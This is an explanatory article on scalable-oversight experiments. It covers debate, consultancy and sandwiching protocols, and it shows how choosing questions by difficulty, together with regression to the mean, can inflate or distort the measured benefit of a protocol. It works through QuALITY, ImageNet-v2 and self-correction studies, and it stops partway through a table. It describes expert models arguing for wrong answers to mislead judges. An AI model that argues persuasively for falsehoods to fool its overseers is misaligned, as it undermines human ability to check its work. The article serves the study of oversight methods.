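# How choosing questions by difficulty biases experiments on AI oversight

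## Oversight experiments and how their questions are chosen

An oversight experiment tests whether someone can tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers come from a more knowledgeable source. Researchers run these experiments because AI systems increasingly produce work that their supervisors cannot check alone. Developers train these systems partly on human ratings, and a rater who cannot see the errors will reward answers that merely sound right. Methods meant to keep supervision accurate in such cases are called scalable oversight.

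In an oversight experiment, the judge is the person or weaker model that gives the final verdict on each question. The expert is the stronger model or better-informed person whose answers or arguments the judge sees. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure, such as a debate between two experts, that helps the judge decide whether an answer is right. An item is a question with its answer options and its answer key. The answer key is the answer that the test counts as correct, though it may be wrong.

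Researchers seldom choose questions at random. They keep questions that people find hard, that a model gets wrong, or on which two models disagree. They have good reasons for this, but it can substantially change the measured benefit of a protocol.

### Protocols, baselines and gain

Oversight experiments have mostly studied debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two experts argue for opposing answers, usually over a fixed number of rounds, and a judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one that survives scrutiny.

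In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. One expert argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge may question the expert before deciding. They designed it as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a single persuasive source may be wrong and nobody contradicts it.

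Even if a protocol beats consultancy, the judge may not have needed help at all. Checking this requires an unaided baseline, which is the judge's accuracy on the same questions without the protocol. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested model judges on questions about short stories. A "naive" judge, who saw only the question and two answers, was right 48% of the time. An "expert" judge, who also had the story, was right 92.5% of the time, which is a reasonable upper bound on what any protocol could achieve. Judges who read a debate but not the story were right 76% of the time. The protocol gain is accuracy with the protocol minus the unaided baseline, which here is 28 percentage points.

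Some publications instead report the gain over a comparison protocol, which can lead to a different conclusion than the gain over an unaided judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debate and consultancy on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also clearly beat the unaided judge where the experts could read a text that the judge could not, but it helped little or not at all on the other tasks. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, since half of its sessions present only the case for the wrong answer.

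Starting accuracy also has to be measured on the same judges who give the final answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each human judge for an answer before and after the session. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Debate's final accuracy was about 9 points higher than consultancy's, but its change from the starting point was about 19 points better, because the debate group started 10 points lower.

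Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, reject judge accuracy as a measure of oversight protocols. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge simply believes it. Because current models are mostly truthful, OpenTrust would beat any real protocol with a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight. When they checked this on a sample of school arithmetic problems, the model chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. They propose measuring instead how much better an expert scores by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They do not apply the OpenTrust example to question selection, but the protocol would score zero on a set of questions kept because the same model had failed them, if it failed them again.

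### Why the expert must know more

An oversight protocol can convey knowledge to a judge only if the expert knows something the judge doesn't. The standard way to create this gap is "sandwiching", which Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The researcher picks a task on which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, then looks for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. Cotra's examples include people who cannot program supervising a model that writes code, people who know very little economics or physics supervising long answers in those fields, and people who speak only one language supervising a translator between two. The more capable group stays out of the process until the end, when its judgements are used to check whether the others succeeded, a check that would not exist for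 a system that outperforms everyone.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment based on the proposal, using an answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with and without a chat assistant that was often wrong. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult.

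| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participant with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The protocol here was plain conversation, and its gain was 18 points on one test and 28 on the other.

An expert can have more information than the judge or more ability. A gap in information is easier to arrange, by hiding a text from the judge, and Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the "blind judge" who has not read the story as a common stand-in for the non-expert. The gap between people and much stronger AI systems will also involve reasoning and skill, so later experiments pair strong experts with weak judges and hide nothing. The size of the ability gap matters in these experiments. When Kenton and colleagues used the same model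 as judge and debater on text questions with no hidden text, the judge did worse with debate than when answering alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when visible-information debate works. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second model acted as critic, and a weaker judge ruled on the solution. In three of five model pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The critic in those three pairings was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it was not measurably better in the other two, where debate made no difference. Five pairings is a small sample, and the three where debate helped were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the pattern.

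### Why researchers filter their questions

A judge who answers an item correctly 95% of the time without help can gain at most 5 percentage points from any protocol. Easy items therefore pull the measured gain towards zero, and a test made up only of easy items cannot distinguish a good protocol from a useless one. Easy items also use up money and judges' time.

A second reason to choose hard questions is that the experiment stands in for scalable oversight, which concerns questions the overseer cannot settle, so questions the judge can settle seem irrelevant. Carro and colleagues therefore wrote questions on ten scientific and technological developments that the general public is unlikely to know about. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks, found most either too easy for current models or unreliably labelled, and used the hardest ones they could find whose answers a program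 can check.

The same reasoning can lead researchers to filter the judges. Bowman and colleagues hired five participants for each test and left one out of the results because that person did far too well alone. On MMLU, the excluded person scored 84% and the others averaged 57%; on QuALITY, the figures were 89% and 49%. Bowman and colleagues call this "a real but unavoidable selection effect" and note that it makes failures of the assistant harder to observe. Including these two people would raise the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. Nobody can compute the gain for the full group, because the paper does not report how the two did with the assistant, but a person who starts at 89% has little room to improve.

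### Three selection rules

One way to choose questions is to keep those that people get wrong. GPQA is a set of 448 science questions that specialists wrote so that a web search would not give the answer away. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its "Diamond" subset holds the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. Requiring correct answers from both experts helps weed out questions with wrong answer keys or unclear wording. The debates run by Michael and colleagues used questions about stories that had passed a similar two-part test, with hurried readers in place of the non-experts.

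A question writer can try each draft question on a model and keep only the ones it gets wrong. Researchers call this adversarial selection. TruthfulQA, one of the nine tasks in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, consists of questions that its makers chose adversarially to test whether models answer truthfully.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two expert models answer questions independently and kept the 620 cases in which the two disagreed and exactly one was right.

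In each case, people or models had to answer the questions before the experiment itself. We call those answers the selection run. The item pool is the full set of questions before any filtering.

### The gain researchers want and the gain they get

The conclusion of an experiment applies to a target population of questions, such as all graduate-level science questions, or all questions that a future overseer will face and be unable to check. Experimenters want to know the protocol gain averaged over that population, but they measure the average over only the kept items.

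Write *g* for the gain on a single item (the judge's chance of being right with the protocol minus the chance without it) and *s* for the probability that the filter keeps the item. If the item pool is a fair sample of the target population, then on average

gain on kept items − gain over the population = covariance of *s* and *g* ÷ mean of *s*.

The gain measured on the filtered questions matches the gain over the population when selection is uncorrelated with the gain. Filters for difficulty rarely meet that condition. Suppose half of a pool is easy, and a protocol raises the judge's accuracy from 95% to 97% on the easy half and from 50% to 70% on the hard half. The gain over the pool is 11 points. An experimenter who keeps only the hard half will measure a gain of 20 points, which is correct for those questions but not for the pool. A filter can also make the gain look smaller than it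 is over the population if it favours questions that the expert can't answer either.

Four things can drive the reported figure away from the wanted one.

When only a few people or models try each question in the selection run, some questions look hard just because those few happened to miss them. New judges will do better on these questions even without an oversight protocol. An experimenter who uses the low score from the selection run as the baseline will wrongly attribute that improvement to the protocol.

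Filters for difficulty let through questions with wrong answer keys because capable people and models are repeatedly marked wrong on them, as they are on hard questions. Filtering can therefore raise the share of such questions well above their share in the pool. On these questions, a protocol that leads the judge to the true answer lowers the measured accuracy.

Changing the mix of questions affects the result even when every answer key is right and every difficulty is known exactly, as in the example of the two halves. The mix can also change in ways other than difficulty. A filter may favour certain subjects, or questions that depend on a missing fact over those that depend on a long chain of reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' results show how much the benefit of debate varies with the kind of task.

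Judges may also behave differently on a filtered set of questions. In an experiment by Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the instructions to the model judge explained that the questions had been selected for difficulty, with fewer than half of five hurried readers answering each one correctly. A judge that knows this has reason to distrust whichever option looks obvious, a habit that would mislead it on ordinary questions. Radhakrishnan did not test for this effect. Judges who learn the right answer after each question, as Bowman and colleagues' participants did, could pick up the same habit from experience. Those participants improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of their assisted work, but their questions were a random sample from each test, with no added filter that would reward the habit.

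Selecting questions by difficulty is harmless if the claim covers only the kept questions and the baseline is measured after the selection. For that baseline, judges like those in the experiment must answer the kept questions, or a random sample of them, in the same format. The gain is then a fair estimate for those questions, where accuracy means agreement with the answer key. Bowman and colleagues' comparison meets these conditions for its questions but not for its participants. They drew separate random samples of 100 questions for the assisted and unaided conditions, so chance differences between the samples add a standard error of at most about 7 points to the gains of 18 and 28 points, but no systematic error.

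## Regression to the mean when difficulty is measured from a few answers

A question can look hard only because the few people who answered it happened to miss it. Questions picked for extreme scores on such a noisy measure tend to score closer to the average when measured again, an effect called regression to the mean. Francis Galton described it over a century ago, after finding that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, which recounts the discovery, warns that people easily mistake regression for the effect of a programme without an equivalent comparison group.

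### How far a score moves

Let *p* be an item's true accuracy, the share of all people like those in the selection run who would answer it correctly. The experimenter sees only *n* answers, of which *k* are correct. The likely value of *p* depends on *k* and on the pool the item came from. A Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* is a convenient way to describe how *p* varies across the pool. Its mean is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), and a larger *a* + *b* means the items are more alike in difficulty.

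The density of *p* in the pool is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1−p)ᵇ⁻¹. The probability of a particular sequence of *n* answers with *k* correct is pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. By Bayes' rule, the product of the two describes the items that scored *k*. It is proportional to pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1−p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which is another Beta distribution, with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*. Its mean is

expected true accuracy = (*a* + *k*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*).

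This is a weighted average of the item's observed score, *k* ÷ *n*, and the pool's mean. The observed score gets weight *n* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*) and the pool's mean gets the rest, so the pool's mean counts as much as *a* + *b* extra answers.

In a hypothetical pool of 2,800 items, each item's accuracy *p* follows Beta(2,2), so the average is 50% and most items are well away from 0% and 100%. Five people answer each item, and the experimenter keeps the items that at most two people got right.

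| Correct answers out of five | Items | Accuracy in the selection run | Expected accuracy of new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 22.2% |
| 1 | 500 | 20% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 600 | 40% | 44.4% |
| All kept items | 1,400 | 24.3% | 35.7% |

The experimenter keeps half the pool. Accuracy on the kept items rises by 11.4 points when new people answer them, although they receive no help. About one kept item in five is a question that most people would get right.

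The rise is smaller when each item has more answers. If the experimenter keeps the items that fewer than half of the respondents got right, the rise is 40 points with one answer per item, 5.9 points with eleven and 1.7 points with 41. The rise is larger when the items are similar in difficulty, because more of the difference between their scores is then due to luck. *Regressive research*, an article about studies of unconscious mental processes, describes the extreme case. If researchers sort participants into "aware" and "unaware" with a test that works no better than a coin toss, the "unaware" group will appear to perform well without awareness, even though its members are no less likely to be aware than the other participants.

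Beta(2,2) is only an illustration. Real question pools have accuracy distributions with other shapes, and guessing keeps accuracy on most multiple-choice questions from falling near zero. The direction of the effect does not depend on the shape, provided that items' scores differ partly by chance.

### ImageNet-v2

This effect once made image-recognition models look much worse on a new test than they should have. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Its makers gathered candidate images from search engines such as Flickr, showed each to several paid annotators, and kept those that a convincing majority selected as matching the proposed label. An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who select it.

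Benjamin Recht and colleagues later built a replica, ImageNet-v2, to find out whether models had overfitted to the original test images. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the replica, although Recht and colleagues had tried to make the two sets equally easy to recognise. They measured selection frequencies for a new pool of Flickr images, using about ten annotators per image, and then chose images to match the original distribution. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that band.

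*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found the flaw in this matching. The original images had already passed a quality filter, while the new Flickr candidates had not and probably had lower selection frequencies on the whole. Suppose an image from each source has a measured frequency of 0.75. Chance is more likely to have raised the Flickr image's measured frequency, so its true frequency is probably below 0.75, while the original image's is probably above. The Flickr image is therefore probably harder to recognise, even though the measured frequencies match.

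Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of the bias with a simple model. The true selection frequencies of the candidates follow Beta(α, β), those of the original images follow Beta(α+1, β), and *n* annotators rate each image. The matched set then has the distribution

*n* ÷ (*n* + α + β) × original + (α + β) ÷ (*n* + α + β) × candidate pool.

The weights are the same as in the formula for a single item. With α = β = 2 and ten annotators, 71% of the matched set resembles the original images and 29% resembles the unfiltered pool. The mixture approaches the original as the number of annotators, *n*, grows, but never reaches it.

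Researchers cannot detect the problem from the data used for matching. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones, and only new flips will show the difference.

They therefore measured both image sets again, with 40 annotators per image. Recht and colleagues had reported average selection frequencies of 71% for the original and 73% for the replica. The new figures were 85.2% and 80.7%, so the replica went from 2 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. Both averages rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid annotators more and admitted only those with a good record. These changes are unlikely to explain the reversal, because annotators saw the two sets mixed together and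 did not know which images came from which set.

The bias also shows up in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five annotators per image instead of ten, the drop in model accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise were the cause. When they matched on five annotators and checked the result with the others, the selection frequency estimated from the first five was 2 to 3 points too high.

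The last step was to estimate how much of the accuracy drop would remain if the two sets truly matched. The drop averaged 11.7 points across models. Reweighting the replica by the new selection frequencies reduced it to 5.7 points. Frequencies based on forty annotators are still somewhat noisy. A jackknife correction, which estimates bias from how the result changes when one annotator is left out, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model that estimated the distribution of true selection frequencies directly gave a drop of 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5. Some of the remaining drop may also come from selection, because the statistical model treats all annotators as alike even though some are more likely than others to select any given image.

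Oversight experiments select in the opposite direction, keeping items with low scores, so later scores rise. But ImageNet-v2 also shows that the bias can pass from one measure to another, because noise in the annotators' selections distorted the measured accuracy of models. An experimenter who filters questions by the answers of hurried readers can likewise misjudge how hard those questions are for the judges in a debate.

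### Using the selection run as the baseline

In the worked example, if an experimenter reports 24.3% as the unaided baseline and then gives new judges a protocol that has no effect, the experimenter will measure a gain of 11.4 points. If the protocol really adds 10 points, the reported gain will be 21.4 points.

Early studies of self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answers, had a more extreme version of this problem. They used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model retried only the questions it had got wrong. Its correct answers could not be changed, so accuracy could not fall.

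In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated this procedure on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning with five options per question. After two rounds of correction, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 82.0% to 85.5% for GPT-4. They then replaced the model's corrections with random guesses among the options it had not yet tried. If *x* is the accuracy so far and *m* options remain for each wrong answer, one round of guessing raises accuracy to *x* + (1 − *x*) ÷ *m*. With four options left and then three, GPT-3.5 would go from 75.8% to 81.9% and then 87.9%, nearly as high as the 89.7% from its own corrections. GPT-4 would reach 91.0%, higher than the 85.5% from its own corrections. Four rounds would bring either model to 100%.

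Huang and colleagues also ran the procedure without the answer key, so the model could revise any answer. After two rounds, accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 41.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 82.0% to 80.0% for GPT-4. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 started at 75.9% and rose to 84.3% with the key, but fell to 74.7% without it.

Random guessing does well on CommonSenseQA because the answer key is used to eliminate one option each round. Open-ended questions have no options to eliminate, but regression to the mean can still produce a gain. In a pool where a model's chance of answering each item correctly follows a Beta(2,2) distribution, a model that answers every item once scores 50% on average. If it then answers only the missed items again, with no new information, it will get 40% of them right on average, which raises its total score to 70%. If it answers every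 item again and keeps all the new answers, it will still average 50%. Huang and colleagues sampled their models' answers with some randomness, so part of the gain on GSM8K may be due to regression. They did not measure how many errors would have disappeared if they had simply asked the same questions again.

Models have since become better at correcting themselves. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested, including those not advertised as trained for self-correction, could recover from at least some errors inserted into its reasoning. The objection to retrying only wrong answers still applies to these models, because that design can show an improvement even when the correction procedure does nothing.

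An experimenter could easily make the same mistake with debate by collecting the questions that a judge got wrong alone, holding a debate on each, and reporting the share that the judge now gets right as the benefit of debate. That share means little unless the experimenter also knows how many of these questions the judge would have got right on a second unaided attempt.

### Fresh judges on the same items

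Regression to the mean does not bias the measured protocol gain if the experimenter selects the items first, then has new judges answer them, randomly assigned to use the protocol or work unaided. In the worked example, the unaided judges score 35.7% on average, and the others score 35.7% plus whatever the protocol adds, so the difference between these averages is the true gain on those items. The same applies to a comparison of debate with consultancy.

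Medical researchers use a similar design, the crossover trial, in which each patient receives both the treatment and the control. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, an article on trials of pain treatments, recommends this design partly because regression should be about equal in the two conditions. But it notes that a patient who enters the trial during a flare of pain may improve more in whichever condition comes first. In an oversight experiment, including answers from the selection run in the unaided group causes a similar imbalance, because only those answers include the bad luck that got the items chosen. It is also better for each judge to see an item only once, because people remember their answers.

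Even with fresh judges, the questions are easier than the selection run suggested. In the worked example, the true average accuracy on the selected questions is 36%, so it would be wrong to claim that the protocol helps on questions that only 24% of people can answer. If the experimenter had known each question's true accuracy and kept only those below 50%, the average would have been 31%.

### Why rerunning a model can hide the effect

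A language model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are. At temperature 0, the model picks the most probable next word each time, so it almost always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Suppose an experimenter keeps the questions that such a model misses and then runs the same prompts again. The model will score 0% both times, and the measurement will appear to have no noise.

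Yet the model might have answered some of those questions correctly if the wording or the order of the options had been slightly different. Rerunning the same prompt doesn't reveal this, because the wording and order stay the same. A debate changes the prompt by adding a transcript for the judge to read, and some wrong answers will become right whatever the transcript contains. The baseline stays at zero, so the experiment counts all of these changes as gains from the debate. A control prompt that adds text without adding information would show how many answers change for this reason.

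Giving a model the same prompt repeatedly shows how large the noise is. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to four small models, ten times each, at temperature 0.7. The correlation between two runs, computed across questions, ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 across the four models. When answers are scored right or wrong, a model's expected accuracy on a second try at the questions it missed is its average accuracy × (1 − this correlation). That is about 10% for Llama 3.1, which averaged 38.6%, and 2% for Qwen 3, which averaged 47.7%, compared with 40% in the Beta(2,2) pool. The models regress less because they got most questions either right every time or wrong every time. This was true of 1,430 of the 2,000 questions for Llama 3 and 1,716 for Qwen 2.5.

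Scores move much more when a different model answers. Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. But among the 454 analysed questions that Llama 3 got right at most 20% of the time, 163 improved by more than noise could explain and none got worse. Among the 187 that it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli's analysis exaggerates this pattern because it left out questions that both versions always missed, so a question that Llama 3 always missed could stay in only if Llama 3.1 sometimes got it right. Still, a question can be hard for one model for reasons that don't apply to the next. Choosing questions that the first model fails then overstates their difficulty for the second, even if the experimenter has measured those failures precisely.

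Cacioli also compared the two Llama versions using one answer per question at temperature 0. This comparison missed 179 of the 425 questions on which accuracy had reliably changed. The single answer flipped between right and wrong on 329 questions, but 83 of these showed no reliable change over ten samples.

### Before-and-after designs

Regression to the mean can also occur when the baseline comes from the judges' own answers. Carro and colleagues used each judge's first answer as the baseline, and debate's lead over consultancy was about twice as large when measured by change from that baseline as when measured by final accuracy.

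Regression to the mean does not change the average of an unselected group unless the group happened to start unusually high or low. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* gives the example of 50 patients who receive a useless treatment and fill in a noisy questionnaire before and after it. Individual scores go up and down, but their distribution stays the same. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* describes a trial in which the treated group starts below the control group by chance and the treatment does nothing. The treated group's scores rise only part of the way towards the average, so the treatment looks helpful when changes in score are compared and harmful when final scores are compared.

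The debate group may have been such a group. Its judges started 10 points below the consultancy judges, a gap that chance alone would often produce with groups of 92 and 80 judges (the standard error is about 7.6 points). The groups may also have differed in who joined them. Carro and colleagues assigned participants to subtopics at random, but do not say whether they also assigned them to debate or consultancy at random. Average pay was £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, and pay changed during the study, which suggests they recruited for the two conditions separately. They also excluded participants who failed an attention check after the session, so the protocol could have affected who remained.

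When two groups start at different levels, comparing changes and comparing final scores can lead to contradictory conclusions, a problem known as Lord's paradox. According to *Does Exercise Improve Cognitive Performance?*, methodologists agree that researchers with randomised groups should compare final scores, adjusting for starting scores. *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome* also reports a preference in the literature for this adjustment in randomised studies.

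Carro and colleagues do not make the adjustment, but their published figures allow a simple version of it. In the debate group, 34 of the 38 judges who were right at first stayed right, and 19 of the 54 who were wrong changed to the right answer. In the consultancy group, 23 of 41 stayed right and 16 of 39 changed to the right answer. The adjusted estimate below applies these rates to two groups that both start at 46% accuracy, the average across all 172 judges.

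| Debate compared with consultancy | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change from first to final answer | 18.8 points | 2 to 36 |
| Final accuracy | 8.9 points | −6 to 24 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for first answer | 12.2 points | −1 to 26 |

Only the first interval excludes zero, and that comparison is the most vulnerable to a low starting accuracy in the debate group. Adjustment cannot make up for a lack of random assignment, so 12 points is a reasonable middle estimate but not a firm one. Debate's advantage came from judges who started with the right answer, 89% of whom kept it under debate, compared with 56% under consultancy. Debate corrected wrong answers slightly less often than consultancy did (35% against 41%).

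Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain most of debate's 16-point rise from a starting accuracy of 41.3%. Across all the human experiments, accuracy before the session averaged 48.5%. If the debate group started lower purely by bad luck, and none of that luck carried over to the judges' second answers, its accuracy would have risen by about 7 points without any debate. That estimate is probably too high, because people who answer the same question twice within one session tend to repeat their answer. A smaller estimate comes from how often judges switched. Of the 38 who were right at first, four (about 11%) changed to the wrong answer. If aimless switching was equally common among those who were wrong, it would account for about 6 of the 19 corrections and a net rise of only 2 points. Measuring the effect of regression would have required a group that answered twice with nothing in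 between.

Carro and colleagues also report results for "grounded" judges, who held the correct general belief about the topic, and "erroneous" judges, who did not. They sorted judges by a separate question about the general topic, not by their first answer to the specific question. This avoids the most obvious form of regression, in which judges picked for a wrong answer improve because some had guessed. They also removed some responses at random where one kind of judge outnumbered the other, but they based this on general belief too, so it would not have selected for wrong first answers.

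The debate group's low start came from its erroneous judges. Grounded judges began at about the same level in both groups, 61.7% for debate and 60.4% for consultancy. Erroneous judges began at 20.0% in the debate group, compared with 37.5% in the consultancy group and an average of about 33% across the four other human experiments. After debate they rose to 44.4%, a gain of 24 points and the largest of any group of individual judges in the study. A start that was low by chance could also inflate this gain more than any other result, since a return to about 33% would account for about half of it. Carro and colleagues advise treating the differences between grounded and erroneous judges as descriptive, because no change within either kind of judge was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They also note that judges who start lower have more room to improve.

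## Questions chosen because people find them hard

Much of the evidence on debate with human judges comes from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. Its makers labelled about half of the questions hard because hurried readers got them wrong, and debate researchers have mostly used that half.

### How QuALITY labels a question hard

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching. Two writers read each passage, and each wrote ten four-option questions about it. A writer earned a $1.20 bonus for every question that careful readers found clear and most hurried readers got wrong, so the writers were trying to make questions hard for hurried readers even before any filtering.

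Five annotators then read each question and its options, had up to 40 seconds to skim or search the passage, and had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. A missing answer counted as wrong. Separately, three annotators (five for questions in the development and test sets) read the whole passage with no time limit, answered the question and said whether it had a single best answer.

The answer key is the majority vote of the careful readers and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions, dropping those that had no majority answer or that most careful readers thought unclear. They labeled a question HARD if at least three of the five hurried annotators got it wrong, and 3,360 of the kept questions (49.9%) met that standard.

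Five answers is a small sample, and the label also depends on when the annotators saw the question. Their average accuracy under time pressure rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search. Pang and colleagues do not calculate the effect on the label, but a question of exactly average difficulty would have had a 69% chance of being labeled HARD in the first round and a 35% chance in the last. The true drift may have been larger, since the writers were also learning to write harder questions.

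To check the answer key, Pang and colleagues had three new annotators read each of 20 passages without a time limit and answer 367 questions. The annotators' majority vote matched the key on 93.5% of all questions, 97.0% of easy ones and 89.1% of HARD ones, so disagreement with the key was more than three times as common on the questions that hurried readers had missed. These percentages imply that about 163 of the questions were HARD, which gives the 89.1% a standard error of about 2.4 points. A single careful reader would probably match the key slightly less often than the majority vote did.

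The researchers did not repeat the hurried test with fresh annotators, so it is unknown how much better a new group of hurried readers would do on the HARD questions than the first. Some improvement is almost certain, because each label rests on five answers.

The filter also changed the mix of texts. Of the questions about Project Gutenberg fiction, which is mostly science fiction, 54.7% are HARD, compared with 40.0% for articles from *Slate* magazine and 26.2% for other non-fiction. The share of HARD questions varied little by question type.

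### Three debate experiments on the same questions

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used a draft of QuALITY for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, reducing each question to two options. The wrong option (the distractor) had to be one that at least three of the five hurried annotators had chosen or that more than half of the careful readers had named the best distractor. Fourteen writers then argued for one option or the other, quoting up to three short extracts from the passage.

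The judges were 194 new workers, who had 90 seconds with the passage. They saw the passage alone, the passage with the extracts, or the passage with both extracts and arguments. Each worker rotated through the three conditions in a counterbalanced order and never saw a question twice. The unaided baseline therefore comes from new judges answering the same questions, so regression to the mean cannot bias the comparison. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not help further, and accuracy was slightly lower than with the extracts alone.

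Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge altogether. They took HARD questions about Gutenberg stories, kept those that every careful reader had answered correctly, and dropped any that these readers thought could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. They used the careful readers' favourite distractor as the wrong option. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. Michael and colleagues added consultancy only in the last few months of data collection, and the group of debaters changed over time, so the two conditions differ in more than the protocol.

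They asked each judge for a probability before the debate began, but did not measure unaided accuracy. These probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The judges evidently felt they were guessing, which suggests a baseline near 50%. However, people who feel unsure can still guess better than chance, and the third experiment suggests that they do.

In that experiment, Khan and colleagues applied five conditions to the Gutenberg questions:

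- Every careful reader chose the correct answer.
- Fewer than half of the hurried annotators did.
- Every careful reader rated the question answerable and unambiguous.
- The careful readers' average rating of how much context the question needed was at least 1.5.
- The writer's own answer matched the key.

They also checked the questions for human judges by hand and removed any that made no sense with two options. They allowed only one question per story, which left 200. Human judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate.

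The 60% baseline is also a fresh measurement, but on different questions. Khan and colleagues gave the unaided judges a separate batch of 24, while the main test used 47. If accuracy varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, sampling 24 questions adds a standard error of about 5 points to the baseline, which is small compared with a gain of 28 points. Batches also do not seem to have differed greatly, since accuracy with non-interactive debates stayed between 86% and 92% across several rounds of testing with different questions and debater models.

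| | Judge's access to the story | Unaided | Comparison | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | 90 seconds | 63–70% | Extracts: 72–74% | Extracts and arguments: 68–72% |
| Michael and colleagues | None | Not measured (starting probabilities near 50%) | Consultancy: 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | None | 60% | Consultancy: 78% | 88% |

The ranges in the first row cover three groups of questions that differ in how Parrish and colleagues chose the distractor.

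None of the three teams made the mistake of using the hurried annotators' scores as the baseline. The first row differs from the others more because of the protocol than because of the questions. In Parrish and colleagues' experiment, judges could search the passage themselves, and writers argued independently and could not answer each other. Parrish and colleagues suspect that the lack of rebuttal made the arguments less useful.

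The HARD label reflects how difficult a question is for a hurried reader, and a judge who never sees the story does not face that difficulty. Someone who has not read an obscure piece of science fiction will be near chance on most questions about it, whether or not a hurried reader could answer them. The label is more relevant to the debaters' task. If a reader can settle a question by searching for a keyword, an honest debater can probably settle it with one quotation. Removing such questions should therefore make the measured benefit of debate smaller than it would be over all of QuALITY.

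Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested this, but an analysis of errors also suggests it. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 26% of these debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it was only implicit in the text.

Models that can't see the passage do slightly worse on the questions labeled HARD. Pang and colleagues trained models to answer from the question and options alone, and the best scored 43.3% on the full test and 38.2% on the HARD questions. Random guessing would score 25%. Selecting questions that hurried readers got wrong therefore removed some questions whose wording gives the answer away.

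Researchers still use these questions. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compares debaters optimised to persuade with debaters optimised to help the judge find the truth. It takes debate questions from the HARD subset, following Khan and colleagues.

### A puzzle about distractors

Parrish and colleagues looked at whether the way they chose distractors affected accuracy. About half of the distractors met both conditions, and the rest met only one.

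| Who chose the distractor | Passage alone | With extracts | With extracts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
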